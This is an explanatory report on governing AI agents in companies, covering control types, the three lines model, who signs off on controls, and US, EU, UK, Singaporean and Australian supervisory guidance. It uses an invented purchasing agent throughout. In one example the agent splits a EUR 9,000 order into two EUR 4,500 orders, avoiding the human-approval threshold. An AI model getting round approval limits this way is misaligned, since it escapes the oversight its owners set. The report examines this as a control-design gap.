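# Governing AI agents in companies: who approves the controls, and how risk committees check that they work

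## What is a control on an AI agent, and who in a company deals with it?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a payment service, a customer database or an ordering system. Companies now let agents place orders, change records, move money and alter software. To govern these agents, a company needs someone to approve the limits on what they may do, and someone to check that those limits hold in the running system as well as on paper. The terms used for both jobs come from auditing and risk management and are older than AI.

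A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action or outcome. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for internal auditors, uses a wider definition that includes any action to manage risk and make an organisation's goals easier to reach. By that definition, a training course is a control. The narrower definition is more useful for agents because it lets one ask which control would have prevented, detected or corrected a particular bad order.

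### An invented purchasing agent

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that buys its supplies. The agent reads an employee's request, compares offers, chooses a vendor and places the order through the company's ordering system. It does this 400 times a day. It may buy only from vendors on an approved list, and a person must approve any order above EUR 5,000. About 30 orders a day exceed that amount.

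The other 370 orders go out without human review. Each can be worth up to EUR 5,000, so together they can commit the company to as much as EUR 1.85 million a day. Actual spending would probably be far lower, since many of the orders will be for paper and printer parts. The maximum still matters because the agent could spend that much in a day if something went wrong.

Suppose that before launch the company ran several hundred old requests through the underlying model, and experienced buyers agreed with nearly all of its choices. That amounts to approving the model's outputs, which may be enough for a system that only recommends vendors, since an employee reads each recommendation and can reject it. But if the same model is connected to the ordering system, its output becomes a purchase. The test doesn't cover which systems the agent can reach or whose permissions it uses. It also wouldn't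 reveal that the agent might send the same order forty times if the confirmation message never arrived, because each order would look reasonable to the buyers.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, takes a similar view of risk in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the term US federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order of September 2026, and it does not imply superhuman ability. In a passage quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC wrote that "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions" could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC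 also pointed out that a system can run normally in the technical sense while it takes harmful actions. For example, a dashboard that shows the purchasing agent is online and free of errors does not show whether it is buying the right things.

Practitioners at a June 2026 roundtable in New York went further. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* reports their view that policy manuals and committee reviews remain necessary but do not control an agent at the moment it uses a tool. The article is sponsored content from an event held with Cisco, which sells security products, so it is poor evidence of what banks do. But the argument doesn't depend on who paid for the article. If a committee meets monthly, the agent will have placed some 8,000 orders between meetings.

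### Preventing, detecting and correcting

A preventive control acts before harm occurs. When the purchasing agent proposes an order, the ordering system refuses it if the vendor's number is not on the approved list. Engineers call this kind of software a policy gate. It sits outside the model and allows or refuses each action the agent proposes, or refers it to a person. The same gate can apply the EUR 5,000 rule by referring the order to a person.

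A detective control finds harm after it has happened. Each night a program might compare the day's orders and flag repeats, which would catch the forty identical orders that the vendor check let through. A corrective control limits or undoes the damage. For example, purchasing staff might withdraw the agent's access to the ordering system and cancel any orders the vendors have not yet shipped.

The *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, divides controls into only two types, preventive and detective. It treats correction as part of detection because finding an error is of little use unless someone fixes it in time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, publishes the Green Book and keeps it in line with the internal control framework of COSO, a private-sector committee. Federal agencies must follow it,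 and other organisations may adopt it. For agents, it is practical to list correction separately because detecting and correcting an error often require different people and software. For example, the program that flags repeated orders cannot ring the vendor.

GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, mainly because recovering money after a wrong payment is expensive and sometimes impossible. The case for prevention is stronger when an agent acts quickly. If the comparison of orders runs nightly, up to 400 orders can go out before anyone sees a problem, and if it runs once every five working days, up to 2,000 can. Where managers cannot build a preventive control, GAO advises strengthening the detective ones and running them sooner. The safeguards in the OCC's framework for banks include rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and circuit breakers,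 which halt it when some measure crosses a threshold. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) frames corrective control as a question for executives, namely whether the company can revoke any agent's access within minutes.

Companies commonly write into the agent's instructions that it must buy only from approved vendors. This will probably reduce the number of bad orders, but it is weaker than a preventive control because it works only as long as the model's output follows the instruction. An enforced control is one that engineers have built into the running system so that the agent cannot act outside it, whatever the model outputs. The vendor check in the ordering system is an enforced control if the agent has no other way to place an order. A documented control is one that appears in a policy, a risk register or a design paper, and it may or may not have an enforced counterpart.

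### From the board to internal audit

Companies usually divide this work using the three lines model. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), the United Kingdom's financial regulator had noticed by 2003 that many firms used "three lines of defence". The IIA published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, because a company has to take some risks to succeed. The current statement, IIA (2026), appeared on 8 July and primarily addresses boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that the core of the model has not changed. The first line is management and operations, which own the risks and design and run the controls. The second line is specialist risk functions, which advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent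 judgement on the work of the other two.

In its earlier paper, the IIA stressed that the lines are roles, so one team or even one person can hold roles in two of them. This makes the model easy to fit to any company, but also easy to apply too loosely to agents.

The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it has said the company will accept. It delegates authority and resources to management and oversees the result. Much of the detail goes to a risk committee, a body of the board or of management that sets limits on risk and approves or refuses risky uses. For the purchasing agent, the committee might ask whether EUR 1.85 million a day of unreviewed commitments fits the risk appetite, given the vendor list and the nightly check. The risk that remains after those controls is the residual risk, and a named person must accept it.

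The second-line risk function works between the committee and the business. It might ask why the threshold is EUR 5,000 when EUR 2,000 would send more orders to a person, or whether the nightly check should run hourly. It also reports to the committee on how well the controls work. The IIA regarded second-line roles as part of management's responsibilities and never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines, because their advice and challenge feed into management's own decisions.

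The business owner, here the head of purchasing, is in the first line and owns the risk. Baylor University advises that every agent have its own identity, a named person accountable for its behaviour, and access that fits its task. An agent that can see everything its owner can see has far more access than it needs to buy supplies. Under GAO's standards, management is responsible for the controls over work it gives to an outside provider, so buying the agent from a software supplier does not shift that responsibility.

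Owners also have to watch for agents that remove the segregation of duties. GAO's standards call for different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, and review it, so that no one person controls all of it. If the purchasing agent can add vendors to the approved list as well as order from them, it holds duties that the company used to split between two employees, and the vendor check protects very little.

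The platform team is the engineers who run the shared systems where a company builds and runs its agents. They give each agent its identity and permissions, build the policy gate and keep the logs. Much of this falls under what GAO calls general controls, which apply across all or much of an organisation's technology and allow the controls in individual applications to work. For example, the vendor check is reliable only if permissions properly restrict who can edit the vendor list.

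The IIA's earlier paper counted support functions as first-line, so the engineers who build and run the gate belong there, along with the purchasing department. But if the same engineers also write the company's standard for agent permissions, test other departments against it and report the results to the risk committee, they are doing second-line work too, partly on their own product. The IIA permits this blending, and suggests reporting lines to the board where second-line roles need some independence. FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, is warier. Its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) cautions against in-between labels such as "1.5" or "1B" because they can dilute or fragment responsibility. FMSB was writing for financial firms, but the concern applies to any company whose engineers report on a gate they built. A company can accept the overlap if it decides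 who outside the platform team confirms that the gate works.

Internal audit is separate from all of these roles. It answers to the board, which hires and dismisses its head, and it needs free access to people and data. To stay independent, it does not give assurance on activities that it runs or has recently run. An internal auditor can advise on the design of the purchasing agent's gate, but if auditors choose the thresholds, someone else has to audit those thresholds.

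### Four claims about one rule

A company can make four separate claims about a control: that it is documented, that its design is sound, that it has been implemented, and that it operated over a period. People can easily confuse these claims and offer proof of an early one as support for a later one. In the Green Book, GAO evaluates design, implementation and operation separately and treats documentation as a requirement for all three. The EUR 5,000 rule shows how each claim can be true while the next is false.

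A company's written policy requires a person to approve any order above EUR 5,000. An employee asks the company's AI agent for laptops worth EUR 9,000. The agent finds that two deliveries would arrive sooner, so it places two orders of EUR 4,500. Neither exceeds the limit, so nobody has to approve them. The control worked as written, yet a large purchase went through without a human decision. GAO calls this a deficiency in design, because the control would miss its aim even if it operated as designed. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its aim when operated as described.

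The company then rewrites the rule to add up all orders arising from the same request, which makes the design sound. But engineers build the check only into the web page where employees enter orders, and the agent sends its orders straight to the ordering system through a programming interface that has no check. Evaluating implementation means asking whether the control exists and whether the company has put it into operation, and for the agent's orders the answer is no. A risk committee that has read only the improved policy cannot know this.

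So the engineers move the check into the ordering system itself, where both routes meet. On 1 February they send a trial order for EUR 6,000, and the system holds it until a manager approves, confirming that the control is live. On 3 March a software update switches it off. Nobody notices for eleven working days, during which about 330 orders above the limit go out without approval. The check is running again by 31 March, so anyone who inspects the system that day will find it in place.

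The March failure was one of operating effectiveness, which means whether the control operated as described over a stated period. GAO's evaluation covers whether people or systems applied the control as designed and at the relevant times, how consistently they did so, and by what means. Whoever performs the control must also have the authority and competence to do so, so 30 approvals a day from a trainee with no budget authority would be a deficiency even if every large order had been approved. If the company had relied on e-mail approvals until June and on the gate afterwards, GAO would have it evaluate the two halves of the year separately, as two different controls.

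Under GAO's rules, a control cannot be effectively implemented if it is poorly designed, and it cannot operate effectively unless it is both well designed and effectively implemented. Auditors therefore test design and operation separately, and a clean log does not show that the design is sound. In the laptop case, the log would show an approval beside every order above EUR 5,000, but the split orders never entered the queue.

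Documentation is the exception, since a limit can work without it. An engineer could add a EUR 5,000 cap to the code, and it would hold orders just as well as one backed by a policy. But nobody with the authority to approve the amount would have done so, and the next engineer to tidy the code would have no reason to keep the cap.

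## What do laws and supervisors expect a company to show?

Lawmakers wrote most of the binding rules on company controls before companies had AI agents, and most of the documents that mention agents by name are not binding. A company therefore has to check which firms each document covers and what happens to firms that ignore it. More of these documents apply to banks than to other companies. If the company with the purchasing agent makes furniture, banking supervisors will not examine it, but its own auditors could use many of the questions those supervisors ask.

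### US guidance that leaves agents out

US bank supervisors use the term model risk for the chance that a bank loses money or harms customers because a quantitative model is wrong or staff misuse it. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published guidance on managing this risk, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the OCC's examination booklet on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

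The new guidance covers how banks build, test, use and monitor models, who governs them, and how to handle models from vendors. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. They also excluded software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank runs the purchasing agent, the agent is therefore outside the guidance. So is the policy gate that holds orders above EUR 5,000, because it only compares two numbers. If the agent used a statistical model to forecast how much paper the bank will need, that forecast might be the only part the guidance covers.

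The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. An examiner would therefore need other grounds to object to an unsafe model.

Agents remained subject to supervision. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the agencies recognised that a bank's existing risk management and governance should inform its controls on the excluded technologies. They also promised a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI, including agents. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted in mid-May that this request was still only a plan, and Steptoe's summary of the regulatory background in mid-November did not list one.

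### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of this gap with Bulletin 2026-54, which introduced the examiner framework that warns about simple agents with authority to start transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had released a supervisory framework specific to AI. Before the bulletin, banks had worked mostly from general material on vendors, technology and cybersecurity. The framework is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC joined the OCC in the April guidance but not in this framework.

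The OCC (2026) tells examiners that they may use its framework to supplement their existing work on model risk, technology, compliance and operations. It tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a board may still choose to define one. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. It discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

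The OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Consistent with this, Mayer Brown points out that the OCC writes mostly about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a departure from the framework does not by itself justify a matter requiring attention, the formal finding examiners use to tell a bank to correct a problem. Examiners can still raise concerns about weak controls, but the agency's ordinary standards for legal violations and unsafe practices determine whether those concerns become a formal finding.

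The OCC sorts 16 components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Purpose and risk have one component each, covering what the agent may do and how much harm it could cause. The control pillar includes human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. The oversight pillar includes governance, performance monitoring and reporting, and human oversight again. Resilience covers how a bank contains and recovers from a failure, and also includes cybersecurity again. Assurance includes testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit with independent challenge.

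The other pillars depend on the purpose pillar. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state an agent's boundaries in terms it can test. "The agent orders only from vendors on the approved list and only through the ordering system" meets this standard because an engineer can test whether the agent will order from an unlisted vendor. "The agent buys office supplies responsibly" does not, because no test could prove it false. The OCC adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the action looks reasonable. An order from an unlisted vendor could therefore count as a control failure even if the goods were good quality and the price was low.

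Morrison Foerster explains that, under the oversight pillar, a bank's monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For example, if the purchasing agent sends the same order forty times on one day in the year, its error rate for the year is about 0.04%, and a monthly average would look excellent. Internal reports may also include exceptions to controls, incidents, significant changes and the results of assurance work. A risk committee that sees only the average misses most of this information.

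### What the OCC means by assurance

The OCC describes the assurance pillar as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", which is close to what auditors call operating effectiveness. Much of the evidence companies commonly use doesn't show that controls continue to work. For example, the trial order that the system held on 1 February could not show that the check would be off on some days in March.

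#### Testing

According to the National Law Review, the OCC's examples include adversarial testing, which feeds a system inputs meant to make it fail, and red-team testing, in which people act as attackers. They also include subjective testing and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which a second language model grades the first one's output. These methods differ a lot in value for the purchasing agent. A simple query of the ordering system will show whether an order went to an approved vendor, while a judge model could find the agent's explanation sensible even if the vendor wasn't approved. A judge model is more useful for output with no single right answer, such as a reply to a customer's complaint.

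The amount and frequency of testing a bank needs, and how independent the testers should be, depend on how much the use matters. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough. An agent can respond differently to similar requests, and its behaviour can change when a vendor replaces the model or somebody edits the instructions. If the bank tested the purchasing agent in January and the vendor changed the model in May, the January results are for a version the bank no longer uses.

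#### Records

The bank should be able to reconstruct what an agent did. The National Law Review lists inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes among the records that serve this purpose. In the example of the two EUR 4,500 laptop orders, the ordering system alone would show two valid purchases. An auditor could see that they came from one request only if the bank had kept the employee's request and linked it to both orders.

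According to Crowell & Moring, a bank can compare an agent's activity records with the purpose statement to check whether the agent stayed within its authority, and records of approvals and interventions help show whether people really oversaw it. Steptoe's suggestions for an examination include risk assessments, defined limits on autonomous action, test results, procedures for escalation and override, and a history of incidents and repairs. Both law firms sell advice to banks, so their suggestions may go beyond what an examiner would need.

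Keeping good records also creates a privacy risk. The OCC lists sensitive information in prompts and logs among the risks of AI, and its privacy considerations include collecting less data and deleting it. A bank that keeps every input to a customer-service agent can reconstruct any conversation, but it also holds a large new store of personal data. The OCC lets the bank decide how to balance record-keeping against privacy.

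#### Vendors

Vendors fall under assurance instead of control because a bank cannot produce evidence about a system that its supplier will not let it see. According to the National Law Review, the OCC thinks that ordinary service agreements and security reviews may not be enough here. A bank should consider whether it can see what the supplier's agents do, whether the supplier must announce material changes to a model, and whether the bank can monitor, test, restrict or end the use of the system. The bank remains accountable for its own use even if the supplier rents its model from a company with which the bank has no contract.

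#### Internal audit and challenge

The OCC sets no fixed schedule for audits. Some uses may warrant more frequent or deeper audits because they have serious consequences, change quickly or run with little human involvement. An annual audit might therefore come too late for an agent that moves money.

### Binding law behind the US guidance

A bank that uses an agent keeps all its existing duties, and the framework adds none. If an agent misstates a fee or wrongly closes an alert about money laundering, the bank may have broken consumer protection law or the Bank Secrecy Act, and Crowell & Moring stress that the use of AI does not change the standard for a violation. A bank may therefore need its evidence for a court as much as for an examiner. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which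 found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There can't have been many such suits in 2021, so the percentage probably exaggerates the change, but an increase is plausible.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking regulators, issued an AI framework for state-chartered banks in September 2026, two months before the OCC. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners and part of a general pattern of supervisors applying existing principles to AI instead of writing new requirements. A banking group with both national and state charters could face examiners who use different documents to assess the same agent.

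### Other countries and international bodies

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, cannot bind banks, but national supervisors often build on its work. In June 2026 it circulated a draft of 12 sound practices on AI, and industry objected to parts of it. In the final text of 15 October, the FSB dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and asked for risk-based triggers for human approval.

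Companies already know how to give a new employee a manager, limited access and a leaving date on which the access ends, and agents need all three. But controls on employees also rely on training, conscience and the fear of dismissal, and a company can't count on any of these with software. A trigger such as the EUR 5,000 rule is easier to check, because an auditor can send an order for EUR 6,000 and see whether it stops.

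The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, including cases in which firms added governance after deployment. The examples do not add to the rules that already bind the firms the FCA regulates. Under its regime for senior managers, the FCA can act against an individual who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they run.

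If a company approves an AI agent's limits only after the agent goes live, it cannot fully fix the problem later. Suppose a purchasing agent went live in January and the risk committee approved its limits in April. Even if the limits were excellent and engineers enforced them perfectly from then on, an auditor would have nothing to test the first three months of orders against, because nobody with authority had agreed to any limit for that period. A senior manager would also have difficulty showing that they took reasonable steps during those months.

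The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls from development to retirement. The board and senior management would be responsible for oversight. MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS can consider whether a firm follows them when it assesses how risky the firm is.

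Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the other document, a governance framework for agentic AI, in January 2026. It is voluntary and open to any organisation, so the furniture maker could use it as well as a bank. The authority advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, to choose when a person must approve an action, and to test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. It also advises them to check from time to time that human oversight still works.

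Australia relies on firmer rules that are not specific to AI. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension trustees, and its operational risk standard, CPS 230, has bound them since 1 July 2025. Firms must monitor, review and test their controls for both design and operating effectiveness, as often as the importance of the risk requires. A bank that runs the purchasing agent could not meet this requirement with just a policy document and a successful trial on launch day. APRA's information security standard, CPS 234, also requires internal audit to review the design and operating effectiveness of security controls, including those that outside providers maintain.

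The EU's AI Act is the only one of these documents that is both binding and about AI, and it applies beyond finance. It places duties on deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, when the system counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and judging a person's creditworthiness, so it would cover an agent that sorts job applications but probably not one that buys paper.

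A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already sets. A breach of the deployer duties can bring a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

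The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring, because the supporting technical standards were late. A company with a listed use should confirm which date is now law, so that it knows whether it is already legally required to keep the logs.

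### How the demands for evidence differ

The table sets out what each document would have a company show about an agent, and how firmly.

| Document | Force | What a company would show |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | Nothing specific to agents |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No duties for banks; examiners may use it | Repeated tests, records that reconstruct actions, rights over vendors, audit work |
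| FSB sound practices, October 2026 | Not binding | Triggers for human approval that match the risk |
| FCA good and poor practice, October 2026 | Examples that add no rules | Governance that began before deployment |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed in November 2025 | Not law, but observance can affect supervision | An inventory, an assessment of each use, controls over its whole life |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework, January 2026 | Voluntary | Limits on tools and data, approval points, tests |
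| APRA's CPS 230 | Binding on Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees | Tests of design and operating effectiveness |
| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Binding for high-risk uses from their starting date | Logs, competent overseers, monitoring |

The documents that specifically mention AI agents tend to be the least binding. Australia's CPS 230 has the clearest requirement to prove that a control kept working, and it applies whether the control covers an agent, a clerk or a spreadsheet. A bank in Melbourne would therefore have to show its supervisor more about the EUR 5,000 rule than a bank in Ohio, even though the Ohio bank has far more published material about agents to consult.

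The EU's duty to keep logs is binding, but it is narrower than the OCC's harder question of whether the controls work. A company with six months of complete logs showing an agent exceeding its limits every day would meet the logging duty, though it would face problems over its monitoring duties. The OCC has attached no penalty to a poor answer to its question. A multinational bank can build one set of evidence for all of these supervisors if it starts with tests over time and complete records, since most of the other items depend on them.

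### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Supervisors have practical reasons to prefer guidance to rules. Agents are changing quickly, so a detailed rule from early 2026 could already require tests designed for models nobody uses. Banks also differ in size, complexity and risk, and the OCC tells examiners to allow for this. A small bank whose only AI drafts internal letters should not have to run the tests that suit an agent with access to payments. Rules that prescribe procedures can also lead banks to comply only on paper. If a supervisor required a monthly committee review of every agent, banks would produce the minutes whether or not the agents' limits worked in practice.

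That freedom also creates uncertainty for banks. The OCC gives examiners no scoring formula for risk and assigns no fixed controls to any risk level. Two examiners could disagree about whether the same nightly check on duplicate orders should run hourly, and the bank would have no written rule to settle the matter. The *American Banker* piece criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves, and the November framework only partly addresses this.

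Guidance can also come to work much like a rule. The National Law Review reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, but it still advises banks to pay close attention to it when designing their compliance programmes. The advice is sensible, and most large banks will probably follow it. But a bank that does so takes on much of the burden of a rule without its protection, because meeting every consideration on the list does not guarantee a good result in an examination.

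Others think examiners have too little power. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-enabled risks grow. If that is right, clearer guidance would not help much, because an examiner who found a broken control could still struggle to make the bank fix it.

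The case for flexibility is much stronger for the design of controls than for the records. Whether a threshold should be EUR 5,000 or EUR 2,000 depends on the bank, its vendors and its appetite for risk, and a supervisor in Washington is badly placed to choose. But any bank with a purchasing agent needs to know which agent placed an order, at whose request, and which limits applied at the time, even when the models change. The EU has set a minimum period for keeping logs, and APRA requires tests of operating effectiveness without prescribing any technology. US supervisors could similarly set minimum requirements for records and leave the rest to judgement, although they would first have to decide how much customer data those records may hold.

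## Who signs off on the design of the controls?

Supervisors leave the choice between a EUR 5,000 and a EUR 2,000 threshold to the company, so someone there has to make it and sign off on it. Usually, the business owner and the platform team propose the controls, and the second-line risk function challenges them. A manager or committee with enough authority then approves the design, and a named executive accepts the residual risk.

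Boards rarely sign off on the controls for a single agent. According to A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), they concentrate on commercially significant and higher-risk uses, and should expect to hear how management is implementing the controls.

### What each signature means

The head of purchasing drafts the proposal for the purchasing agent because that department knows what a bad order costs. The platform engineers help because they know which limits the system can enforce. In the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may record what an agent is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must step in. The entry on what the agent is not designed to do matters here because, unless the proposal rules out adding vendors to the approved list, an engineer could later grant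 that permission without contradicting any signed document.

The risk function then looks for what the drafters missed. It might ask what happens when one request for laptops produces two orders, and the head of purchasing has to answer or change the design. Drafters are bad at finding these gaps themselves because they already believe the design works. US bank supervisors applied the same reasoning to models in their 2011 guidance, since replaced, which generally called for validation by people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result.

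The approver needs at least as much authority as the agent will receive. Suppose the head of purchasing may commit the company to EUR 200,000 a month. The agent's limit is EUR 5,000 an order, but its unreviewed orders could add up to EUR 1.85 million in a day. If the head of purchasing alone approved the agent, they would give it more authority than they have. The finance director, or a committee with a larger mandate, has to approve the total.

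Accepting the residual risk is a separate decision from approving the design. The approver judges that the design is good enough to build. The person who accepts the residual risk agrees to bear the remaining losses, such as a few overpriced orders a week that fall under every limit, and should run the part of the business that gains from the agent. If the chief information officer accepted the risk instead, the purchasing department would keep the savings and the technology department would answer for the losses.

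Some of these jobs should not be combined. Nobody should approve a design they proposed. Risk staff who accept the residual risk will later have to report on their own decision. Platform engineers and internal auditors face the same conflict if they sign off on controls that they will later test. The business owner may both propose a design and accept its residual risk, provided someone else approves the design.

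A company of forty people can't fill all these roles. Under GAO's standards for federal agencies, management designs another control to cover the gap when there are too few staff to separate duties. In a small firm, the owner might approve the agent that the office manager proposed, and pay an outside accountant to review the agent's orders each month.

### A committee, the business units or the platform

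Some companies send every use of AI to a central committee for approval. Others let business units approve their own agents within set limits. Still others approve a shared platform once and let every agent on it inherit the platform's controls.

#### A central committee

A central committee sees every agent and can hold them all to the same standard. It would notice, for instance, if two departments proposed agents that negotiate with the same vendor.

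The arrangement fails when there are too many proposals to review. A&O Shearman describe an "explosion" in the number of uses as tools for building agents spread through organisations. If a committee meets monthly and can properly examine ten proposals per meeting, it can handle 120 a year. If departments propose 300, the committee must either skim them or let a queue form, and some departments in the queue will go ahead without approval. In a June survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, IBM (2026) found that 70% thought teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

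Committees also make it unclear who is responsible. If twelve members approve an agent and it goes wrong, each can blame the others, so the minutes need to name the person who accepted the residual risk.

IBM (2025) recommended a narrower role in advice to companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its proposed "AI Board" would review only the higher-risk uses before launch, and business units would have considerable autonomy over the rest. The board would also define the company's risk appetite. Giving it both roles is questionable, because it could stretch the risk appetite to fit a use it likes.

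#### Approval by business units

A purchasing department can approve a small change to its own agent in an afternoon, and it knows its vendors better than a committee does. Delegating these approvals works if the limits are clear enough for staff to tell when a proposal exceeds them.

The unit that wants the agent also decides how risky it is. A manager with a quarterly target has a reason to describe an agent as a drafting aid when it can also send what it drafts. The risk function can reduce this problem by checking a sample of the units' classifications and withdrawing approval rights from units that understate the risk.

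Separate approvals can also add up to a total risk that nobody approved. Five departments might each approve an agent that can commit EUR 500,000 a day, which is within each department's limit but exposes the company to EUR 2.5 million a day. If all five agents use the same rented model, one faulty update could affect them all at once. A department that looks only at its own agent will not see the total exposure or the shared dependence on one model. Morrison Foerster list interdependencies among the factors a bank may assess, and concentrations among the matters it may report internally.

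#### One approval of the platform

For years, US federal agencies have used a version of platform approval for ordinary information systems. In the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for them, several systems can inherit "common controls" from one provider, such as a shared data centre. A senior official still authorises each system and explicitly accepts the risk of running it.

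For AI agents, the common controls might be identity, logging, a policy gate and a way to shut an agent down. The risk function can examine these thoroughly once, and engineers don't have to rebuild them for every department. IBM's June analysis offers some support for building controls in. Organisations that did so had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance, and deployed 16 times as many agents. But IBM sells this kind of technology, and companies that build good controls may be better run, so the figures don't show that the controls caused the difference.

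The approval fails when people rely on it for questions that nobody asked about the platform. Suppose a company approves a platform whose gate checks the value of every order. The personnel department then uses the platform to run an agent that rejects job applicants. The agent spends nothing, so the gate never stops it, and it could turn away 2,000 people while the control works as designed. The gate also enforces whatever limit someone enters, sensible or not.

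An error in a shared control exposes every agent that relies on it. Agents built into a supplier's software may never go through the platform, even if staff assume that its approval covers them.

Combining approaches avoids the worst of these failures. The company approves the platform's shared controls once, lets business units approve low-risk uses of the platform, and sends other uses to a committee with time to review them. Each agent still needs a named owner and a decision about its own limits. This works only if the company has a consistent way to tell which uses are low-risk.

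### How sign-off rises with authority

In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI in banks with the history of electronic trading, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). In both cases, the technology first supplied inputs to human decisions, then worked alongside people as a co-pilot, and finally acted as an agent that executed its own decisions. Hsu said the harm from weak controls rises steeply across these stages, and that banks should settle controls and accountability before moving to the next one.

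A company can follow the same steps with a single agent. Market Business News points out that giving software access to a supplier's catalogue is a different decision from letting it place orders without approval. The head of purchasing could reasonably allow the agent to read the catalogue. Placing orders commits the company's money, so permission to do it needs approval from someone more senior and a spending limit.

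#### The OCC's factors and tiers

The OCC gives its examiners an illustrative method for sorting uses by risk. Steptoe lists its seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the company can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance. Explainability means whether someone can trace an output to a reason that satisfies the bank's legal duties, such as telling a customer why it refused a loan. Provenance covers where the system came from, including whether the bank built it or relies on a third party.

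The method sorts uses of AI into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as uses where the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions and, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), payment bots that act on their own. Legal 500's examples of Tier 2, the high-risk tier, include AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Tier 3 falls between Tier 2 and Tier 4, which covers internal tools that stay under human control and expose no customer or financial data.

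Two of these examples involve lending. In real-time credit decisioning, the system decides whether to lend, while in assisted underwriting it helps a person decide. The model could be the same in both, so the difference in tier comes from how much of the decision the bank has handed over to the system.

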